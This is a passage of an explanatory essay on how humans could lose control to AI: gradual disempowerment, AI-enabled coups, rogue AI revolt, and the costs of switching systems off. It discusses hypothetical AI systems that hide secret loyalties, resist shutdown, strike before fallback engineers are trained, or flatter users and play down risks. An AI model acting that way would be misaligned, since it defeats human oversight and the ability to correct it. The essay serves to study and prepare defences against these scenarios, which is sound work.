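The government is now rich enough to replace all $450 billion of lost wages and still have $150 billion more than before, so no one has to become poor. But it would lose much less revenue by neglecting people. Before, bad schools or a long strike that cut wages by a tenth would have cost it 6 per cent of its revenue, and more if profits fell too. Now the same cut in wages would cost it half of 1 per cent. If a single AI company paid a fifth of all revenue, its threat to move abroad would put $180 billion at risk, four times what all the country's workers pay in tax.

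Citizens could still vote, but the government might one day want to ignore the result. In the past, citizens could respond by stopping work or withholding taxes, and could hope that some police and soldiers would refuse orders to act against them. Strikes and tax revolts would cost this government little, and refusals would become rarer if AI systems did the policing. People living on state payments would also risk losing them if they protested. Kulveit and colleagues therefore warn that redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people dependent on the state at the same time as it stops needing them.

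Political scientists already study countries that live mainly on income such as oil revenue, which they call rentier states. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich examples that spend heavily on their citizens' health care, schooling and public-sector jobs. Their citizens have little say in who governs them, so they illustrate relative disempowerment better than poverty. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also makes the comparison with rentier states, but it is wrong about these two countries when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and that a core reason is that such states have no incentive to look after them.

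Other resource-rich countries have turned out differently. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and still is, although it also taxes wages heavily. Venezuela elected its governments for about four decades while relying largely on oil, and later became authoritarian. In a 2015 review, the political scientist Michael Ross concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian regimes last longer. The institutions a country has when the money arrives seem to matter a great deal, though Venezuela shows that good ones don't guarantee that democracy will last. The comparison may understate the risk from AI, because an oil state still needs people as soldiers, police officers and officials, and a heavily automated state might not.

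*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. Acting early makes sense, but on its own the tax would create the state in the example. Citizens would be safer with a claim on the money that a government could not easily cancel, but such a claim is hard to arrange. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut.

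### Measured goals and lost skills

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano described a different kind of drift, which he called "going out with a whimper". Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that somebody can measure quickly. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than safety. At first, an AI system that reduces reported crime also makes people safer. Later, the easiest way to reduce reports may be to discourage victims from making them. Companies that pursue profit would at first make what customers want, but might later mislead customers and influence regulators.

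For a while, people could notice each problem and choose a better measure. Eventually this would become too complicated, and they would hand it to AI systems that also pursued something easy to measure. Fortunato observes that people already pursue what is easy to measure, as when schools teach to the test. The companies that build AI agents also respond to markets and governments that reward capability and speed, so an agent and its maker can both pursue the wrong thing.

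In Christiano's account, the drift comes from AI systems that pursue slightly wrong goals, so better ways of telling them what people want would help. Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could continue even if every system followed its instructions well, because the instructions come from companies and agencies under pressure to compete.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "erosion of control" that does not require bad measures or an indifferent government. AI systems begin by writing emails, then run projects, and eventually manage supply chains. Each step speeds up business, so firms need more AI to keep pace. Meanwhile, people lose their skills, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and switching the systems off begins to threaten their livelihoods. This extends the second premise to a whole economy, and it could leave even a well-meaning government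 with only nominal control.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system pursuing its goal could bring about the same end state by a separate route, and that the end state deserves more attention than any one route to it. It compares that state to the "tutelary power" imagined by Alexis de Tocqueville, a nineteenth-century French political writer. Such a power is mild and looks after people as a parent would, but it keeps them in childhood permanently. The routes still matter for prevention because they need different remedies. A better measure of crime, for example, would not restore a lost skill.

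### Whether owners and voters could stop it

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought replied in detail to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He accepts that people may lose their wages. But the $2,850 billion of profits in the example belongs to people unless AI systems can own property. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could add copies so easily that those wages might fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The economic argument therefore points to a few very rich people rather than a world in which nobody has influence.

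In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors expected the assumption about AI rights to matter most and to fail first. Some people already want to give AI systems a legal form. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses one, the A-corp, through which AI systems could come to control a large part of the economy. The paper responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

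Aligned AI would strengthen this objection because it would obey courts and elected governments. If a court ordered a ministry to change how its AI system assessed benefit claims, the system would comply. A newly elected government could redirect every system in its ministries within days, whereas reforming a human civil service takes years. The objection is strong as long as votes decide who governs, but it does not show that votes would still decide this once a government could ignore them with little consequence.

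Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people at the top would lose power. He thinks a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. Honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger, and a group that small could probably agree on limits. He guesses that a world in which AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

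A strong position does not always last, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay about the English landed aristocracy, who were powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. British ministers still govern in the name of a king who decides almost nothing. But the monarchs knew they were losing power, since Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove out another along the way.

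A slow decline would also give people time to respond, and Davidson suggests that much of the work on the problem can wait until it is clearer. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because they are often selfish and incompetent. One participant in the online discussion was less sure that honest advisers would be enough, because people's preferences conflict. Someone who wants prosperity next year and influence in twenty years may get prosperity but lose influence, even if no AI system disobeys.

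In his strongest case for the drift argument, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies competing across several power blocs. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell those. People who see the danger use AI less, and their share of the economy shrinks. He found this version more convincing than he had expected.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption in accounts of gradual loss of power, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This may not hold, because mass unemployment could reduce the spending that pays for new data centres, or bring down a government that had allowed it. The change may also come in stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents, and during the first stage employers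 would still need people.

The drift argument is fairly persuasive about ordinary citizens, provided that AI does replace most human work. It is much weaker about owners and leaders, who would have the means and motive to hold on to power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that assessing lost influence involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. If a few hundred people decided everything, humans would still be in control even though parliaments and voters had lost their power.

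### When a few people take control

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how that could happen quickly and on purpose. In most of its scenarios, the AI systems do what they are told, but too few people control them.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies. Davidson, interviewed by Filan in AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, draws on a book by Naunihal Singh to explain how coups work. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so each tries to be on the side that will win. Plotters therefore have to convince them that the outcome is already decided, for example by announcing on the radio that the generals support the new government. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest believe the outcome is decided. This resembles the two stable states Christiano described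 for AI systems.

Many would-be rulers have also failed because too few people would cooperate with them. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be too, so a president who wanted to rule illegally would get little help from them. After a coup in Ghana, dissatisfaction was so widespread that the military rulers eventually handed power back. Elected leaders can remove the checks on their power one at a time, as Venezuela's did, but they still need officials and supporters to go along with each step.

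Forethought identifies three risk factors that could weaken this protection. First, a leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader alone. This could happen openly, since heads of state are often the formal commanders of their armed forces and can justify demanding obedience. Second, executives at an AI company might build systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to them. Third, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better at strategy and weapons research than anyone else's. These factors reinforce each other. For example, auditors with weaker AI than the executives would be less likely to discover a secret loyalty.

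A coup of this kind could succeed even if the AI systems were misaligned and no one knew. They might help the plotters gain power and later take it from them.

All three risk factors require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared. An AI's loyalty, whether open or secret, would matter little until governments and armies used AI widely, so armed forces' slowness to adopt it offers some protection. But Davidson suggests that a tenth of an automated force could be enough to seize power if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The remaining human soldiers might still resist, as might courts, legislatures and rival companies with equally good AI. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many people have access to the best systems.

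### Revolt, drift and seizure

Institutions could lose power through a revolt by AI systems, through drift, or through a seizure by people who control AI.

| | Who intends it | What warning there might be | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | AI systems | Bad test results and small incidents, unless the systems wait for a good chance | Aligned AI, independent monitoring, and soldiers and services that can work without AI |
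| Drift | Nobody | Years of slow change, such as a falling share of tax from wages | Laws on ownership, tax and political representation |
| Seizure | A few people | Disputes over who commands AI systems, purges of officials, secrecy about what the best AI can do | Divided command, outside audits, and wide access to advanced AI |

Drift can make a takeover by AI more likely, which is partly why the co-author who replied to critics online was interested in it. Citizens who had already lost their influence over the army could do little to stop a revolt or a coup.

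The remedies for drift are the least satisfactory. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to avoid a limit the more money it costs them, and countries that refuse to adopt it may become the richest. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic review, offers no better solution and calls all the known options horrible.

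Remedies can also conflict. An AI system that always obeys its operator will not revolt, but it would be ideal for an operator who wanted to stage a coup. Forethought therefore wants military AI that sometimes refuses an order, even when a leader insists that the order is legal. Such a system would need its own judgement, and people might struggle to overrule it if that judgement were bad. Putting all advanced AI into one government project could slow a reckless race and protect the models from theft, but it would give a few people sole use of them.

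Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of AI weapons, and giving people an off-switch that does not rely on the AI. These measures would make both a revolt and a seizure of power harder, but they would not slow drift, because every officer could follow the rules while the state depended a little less on its citizens each year.

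## Whether people could take back control

The sixth premise is that people could not undo a takeover, whether they lost power in a revolt or through slow drift. Companies and governments have often had to recover from the sudden loss of computer systems they relied on, so more practical experience bears on this premise than on those about what AI systems might want.

### Four steps

To take back control from an AI system, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide to act, carry out the decision, and live without the system until they can replace it. The three-part test of effective control leaves out the decision to act, which people can fail to make even if they could do everything else.

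Noticing is easy when a service stops but much harder when it carries on. The hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for about six months. The companies saw the blackout at once but had missed the intrusion. (The days that passed before anyone stopped the attack on Hugging Face are a more recent example.)

Officials who notice an attack may still not know whom to act against. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior officials advising the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The agents controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Participants found that they badly needed to know who was behind the attack, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. A government that mistook rogue AI for a hostile state might start a war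 with that state while the AI kept running.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching a system off is often a practical and effective safeguard. It works if people identify the danger in time, can reach the machines responsible, and do not create a greater hazard by stopping them. People need not understand the fault first, because automatic limits can cut a system off at the first warning sign. But stopping a system does not undo what others have already done on its advice. If an AI system has sent faulty maintenance orders to a railway for a month, engineers who switch it off still have to find every bad repair.

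AI companies are already building ways to stop AI systems in an emergency, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade these measures.

### Why delegation is hard to undo

When Filan asked why people could not simply take work back from AI systems, Christiano said one reason is that they would have nobody else to give it to. If nothing else can do the work about as efficiently, people may worry about AI's effect on the world and still have no good way to opt out. A firm that gave up AI alone would lose business to its rivals, so firms would have to agree to give it up together.

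The other reason is that the systems could stop people from taking back control. Christiano imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability. People who discovered late that things were going badly might find that the systems had seized "the machinery by which you could have chosen to delegate to someone else".

The inefficiency of living without AI might not stop people from taking back control. Countries at war have rationed food, fuel and clothing for years, and a society that feared for its survival might accept a much poorer life without AI. The lack of an alternative to AI would stop them only where people would die before they could arrange one. Resistance by the AI systems is a more serious obstacle, but only if the earlier premises are true and the systems are willing and able to resist.

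Richard Ngo also asked whether people could recover from a revolt if AI systems ran only basic infrastructure and not the armed forces. That depends on how people would weigh the decision to switch the AI systems off.

### When switching off is worth the cost

Suppose officials suspect that an AI system is heading for a takeover. Let s be the probability they give to this, L the loss from a takeover, D the cost of switching the system off, and w the chance that switching it off works. They pay D whether or not they were right. They avoid the loss only if the danger was real and the switch works, so on average they save s × w × L. Switching off is therefore worth the cost if

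s × w × L > D

which is the same as

s > D / (w × L)

Suppose L is 1,000, in any unit of harm, and the switch is sure to work. If people can manage fairly well without the system, D might be 20, and they should use the switch once their suspicion exceeds 2 per cent. If hospitals, food deliveries and the power grid all depend on the system, D might be 300, and the threshold rises to 30 per cent. If the switch then has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 60 per cent.

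A threshold of 2 per cent means accepting many false alarms. Out of 50 cases in which officials put the probability of a real threat at 2 per cent, one would be real on average. If each shutdown causes a loss of 20, fifty shutdowns cause a loss of 1,000, which equals the loss they would prevent. Few governments would keep ordering shutdowns after the first ten false alarms, so real officials would probably wait longer than the formula recommends.

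Of Christiano's two reasons, the lack of an alternative raises D and resistance lowers w. This also suggests an answer to Ngo, because D depends mainly on who can run vital services, and w on who commands armed force and can reach the machines.

| | People can run vital services (D = 20) | Only AI can run vital services (D = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| People command the armed forces (w = 0.9) | 2% | 33% |
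| AI systems command the armed forces (w = 0.1) | 20% | No suspicion is high enough |

In this example, people still have a reason to act if they have lost only the army or only the infrastructure. If they have lost both, they can expect to gain at most 100 by trying and to lose 300, so they would do better to leave the systems running even if they were certain of the danger. The numbers are invented, and different ones would change when it makes sense to act. A determined population might fight on anyway.

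The formula covers a single decision, but officials can usually wait for better evidence. Waiting is risky if D is rising and w is falling. Suppose that this year their suspicion is 5 per cent, D is 80 and w is 0.9. The threshold is about 9 per cent, so they wait. Two years later, much stronger evidence has raised their suspicion to 30 per cent. But more services now depend on the system and it runs in more places, so D is 250, w is 0.5 and the threshold is 50 per cent. The gap between their suspicion and the threshold has grown from about 4 percentage points to 20.

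The people who decide whether to shut down an AI may bear most of the cost of a shutdown but only a small share of the losses from a takeover. If shutting down its best product would cost a company the full 20, and only 50 of the 1,000 lost in a takeover would fall on the company, it would need to be 40 per cent sure of a takeover before a shutdown was in its own interest. This is a good reason to give somebody outside the company the power to order a shutdown.

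### Recovering from attacks and faults

The attack on Ukraine's grid is the most encouraging case, because the power companies recovered even though the attackers tried to prevent it. The attackers took over the control software of three companies, disconnected substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers, damaged the equipment that linked control rooms to substations, and flooded a call centre with calls. The companies sent engineers to the substations to reconnect the power by hand, and restored it within about six hours. A year later hackers cut off power to part of Kyiv, and engineers again restored it by hand, in little more than an hour.

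The control centres were still not fully working more than two months after the first attack, so people had to do work that the software used to do. American specialists warned that utilities in the United States might find this harder because they were more heavily automated. So the engineers succeeded partly because Ukraine's utilities were less automated.

In June 2017 the shipping company Maersk lost nearly its whole computer network to NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine but that spread around the world. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Meanwhile, staff took bookings through personal email and messaging apps, and the chairman later said volumes had fallen by only 20 per cent. Maersk put the cost at up to $300 million, about 1 per cent of that year's revenue.

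Maersk was also lucky. It had about 150 copies of the data that controlled access to its network, and they backed each other up. Because they were connected, the attack wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline beforehand. Staff carried its contents to England and rebuilt the network from them. The company had far more backups than it appeared to need, but none that would reliably survive a failure affecting all of them at once.

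In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations by sending them a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed computers could not start properly to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. About 97 per cent of the affected software was working again six days later. One insurance firm estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

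Delta Air Lines took longer than its rivals to recover from the CrowdStrike outage and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews could not catch up with the disruption. Delta had planes, pilots and passengers, but its staff could not work out by hand which pilot should go where. Airlines that did not use CrowdStrike had far less trouble.

These cases suggest that people can restore a basic service within hours or days if they keep the staff, equipment and records to do it. The losses were large but bearable. However, each of these organisations could draw on a society that was still working. Maersk bought new computers and flew its engineers around the world, and Ukraine's engineers had roads, fuel and telephones. If AI systems ran most of the economy and people had to switch them all off at once, there might be no outside help. Sienicki and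 Sienicki point out that electricity supports communications, which support deliveries, which support hospitals and food supplies. A government could have plenty of engineers and spare parts but be unable to get them where they were needed.

The attackers in Ukraine were also human, and they caused a few hours of damage but did not keep control of the grid. The three cases provide little evidence about systems that would keep trying to regain control.

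### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's AI from its systems. Anthropic wanted contracts that would restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for all lawful purposes. When talks failed in February, it declared the company a supply chain risk, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

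By then the models were deeply embedded in military systems and in the systems of other large suppliers. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals were calling small AI companies in April. In June the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. Maven, the targeting system, had moved months earlier.

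The Pentagon had planned to stop using Anthropic's products by the end of August but did so only in early October, a little over seven months after its decision. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that relays BBC coverage, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Spanish newspaper Qué!, says that nobody explained the delay.

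Courts disagreed about the decision while the department carried it out. In August a judge in California called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A company has every right to challenge such an order, but a government trying to switch off a dangerous system might face the same kind of challenge with much less time to wait for a ruling.

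Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven, said in October that the change had not affected operations. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models it can run itself, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar and Michael both have reasons to play down any disruption, and no outside body has published an assessment of the change's effects. Michael did admit, however, that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

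The case is good evidence that a large institution can replace one supplier's AI within months, even while that AI is helping to run a war, but poor evidence that the institution could manage without AI. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. A military that gave up every AI model would need to find those planners again or accept a much slower campaign. Claude also did nothing to prevent its removal, so the case does not show whether an institution could replace an AI that resisted. Switching models would not help if all the replacements shared a dangerous flaw.

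### Skills that fade

The planners would also have to remember how to do the work. Bainbridge warned more than 40 years ago that people lose skills they no longer use, but researchers have only recently begun to measure the effect for modern AI. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 of the procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

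That is a drop of about a fifth in a few months. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the clinics performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may explain part of it. When the same doctors did use the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier rate, which suggests that something besides their unaided skill had changed. The study is a warning that skills might fade quickly, but it needs repeating with random assignment.

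Institutions can also revive a skill. The US Navy largely gave up teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary, and brought the lessons back in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. This was fairly easy because the method was in books and some people still knew it. It would be harder to learn to run a factory by hand if AI had designed it and no person had ever run it.

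Managers can speed up the loss without meaning to. One US official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official reasonably wanted people to learn a new skill, but an office with that rule will get less practice at working without AI unless another rule requires it. Such an office could ask for one piece of work a month done entirely without AI.

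### Last resorts

If AI systems had already spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

| Option | Would it work? | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse | Highly uncertain, because buildings and modern equipment give some protection | Severe damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
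| Shutting down the global internet | Probably only in part, because the network has many owners and spare routes | Disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services |
| Releasing specialised AI programs to crowd out or delete the rogue AI | Unknown, because the idea is still speculative | The programs might themselves escape control |

An electromagnetic pulse might harm people more than it harmed the AI, since people would need computers and electricity to respond to the AI's next move. Other governments could also mistake the explosions that created the pulse for the start of a nuclear war. An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

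The specialised programs would do less damage, and Vermeer thinks they may be more likely to work. But a program with strict limits might lose to a rogue AI, and one with enough freedom to win might be too hard for people to control. The program's makers could give it whole data centres to run on, which would be an advantage over a rogue AI that might have to scavenge for computing power.

On the scale used earlier, an option that causes 400 units of harm and has a 30 per cent chance of working is not worth taking, even if officials are certain of a takeover. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. However, he deliberately considers an extreme case in which the AI is spread across the world and can survive without people to maintain it. AI systems that still needed a few large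 data centres would be much easier to stop, and Vermeer notes that if officials could identify specific targets, cutting the power to them would be a better option.

This makes it important to prevent an AI system from spreading. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger protection for model weights, the files that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run another copy, so people can be sure they have switched a model off only if they know where all the copies are.

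*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the formula, D is very high in the costly cases and w is close to zero in the impossible ones. Gruetzemacher argues that the impossible cases call for immediate spending on resilience, to limit what an AI system could attack. This is sensible because no emergency plan can help when control cannot be regained. But officials in a crisis may be unable to tell which kind of case they are in, and they might give up too soon if they wrongly conclude that recovery is impossible.

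### Keeping the cost of switching off low

People have much more influence over D than over an AI system's aims, and most ways of lowering D use ordinary engineering and management. The obvious one is a fallback that keeps a vital service going when the AI system that normally runs it is off. The fallback does not have to perform as well as the AI. If a city's water company can supply enough safe drinking water under manual control, but not enough water for gardens and car washes, people can live with the AI off for months.

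Not every service needs a fallback. A hospital ward can be in trouble within minutes of losing power, and a city within days of losing water, but a country could do without AI-written advertising indefinitely. Governments could rank services by how soon people would start to die without them and pay for fallbacks for the most urgent first. Covering water, electricity, food, emergency care, basic communications and enough of the armed forces to protect them would cost far less than maintaining a human-run copy of the whole economy.

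Organisations also have to test their fallbacks, as Maersk's backups show. The most convincing test is to switch the AI system off for a day and run the service without it. This gives staff practice and shows managers what D really is, which they may otherwise learn only in an emergency. A badly run test could harm patients or passengers, so a company might begin with one branch on a quiet night. The AI system should not design the test, keep the backup or write the report on how it went, because a fallback that depends on the system it is meant to replace will fail when people need it.

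Using several AI suppliers makes it easier to drop any one of them, as the Pentagon found. It is cheap because companies compete to provide AI, and it protects against bankruptcies and price rises as well as misbehaviour. But it works only as long as the other suppliers' systems remain trustworthy. Keeping people who can do the work without AI protects against all AI systems failing at once, but costs much more.

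Competition discourages this spending, but regulators could require every company to keep the same minimum number of trained staff, just as they require banks to hold capital in case of losses. No such regulator exists for countries. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. The argument has some merit, since a country that can survive losing its AI is also harder to attack. A government that expects a short race may still decide to go without that resilience.

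Fallbacks could end up putting more services at risk, because people who know they can switch a system off with little disruption may trust it with more. That is acceptable if they add a fallback each time they delegate something new, but they could easily promise a fallback without building it, or cut one later.

### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in a 2020 post that the date that matters in an AI takeover is the point of no return, not the day the AI takes over. After that point, people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it much. It could come years before any AI system disobeyed an order, and might pass without anyone noticing.

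Kokotajlo's definition concerns a particular group of people, who might lose their influence because a government stopped listening to them, even though that government could still switch the AI off. The stricter definition used here is the moment after which people can no longer restore their control, even if they all want to. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly call disempowerment permanent only if no realistic means of restoring control remain, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. They add that failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

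Suppose the last engineers who can run a country's power grid by hand retire in 2040, and its AI systems revolt in 2045. After 2040 nobody could restart the grid without AI, but the government could still train new engineers. If training takes three years, it could start in 2041 and be able to switch the AI off in 2044. The country passes the point of no return only when fewer than three years remain before the revolt, or when the AI systems would prevent the training.

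If a misaligned system detected that people had begun training engineers as a fallback, it might act before the first of them graduated, because its chance of success would soon fall. Rebuilding a fallback could therefore be more dangerous than keeping one. Rebuilding is still better than depending indefinitely on the system behaving well, but the danger is a good argument for replacing the last engineers before they retire.

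Gradual loss of influence also has a point of no return, though a less definite one. Citizens who have lost their say over a government funded by AI profits may still be able to win it back if the elite is divided or the army is sympathetic. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, the question is whether delegation remains reversible in practice, not just whether people have a formal right to withdraw it.

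Help in restoring human control can also come from abroad. France could not free itself after its defeat in 1940, but allied armies based elsewhere helped to free it four years later. Shulman suggests that some states might fall to their AI systems while others stayed under human control. In that case, people in the other states could still help a country that could no longer free itself.

Shulman said he could imagine this happening but did not describe it as the most likely outcome. Several centres of power would have to be closely balanced, and some would have to lose control of their AI before the rest had learned how to align theirs. He tended to expect one of two extremes. Either people use fairly well-aligned AI to make better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, or they lose the ability to reverse things and go on to lose nearly all control over the future. The surviving states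 would also need AI, or weapons that work without it, good enough to hold off the states that had fallen. If every country had bought its AI from the same two or three companies, there might be no surviving states to send help.
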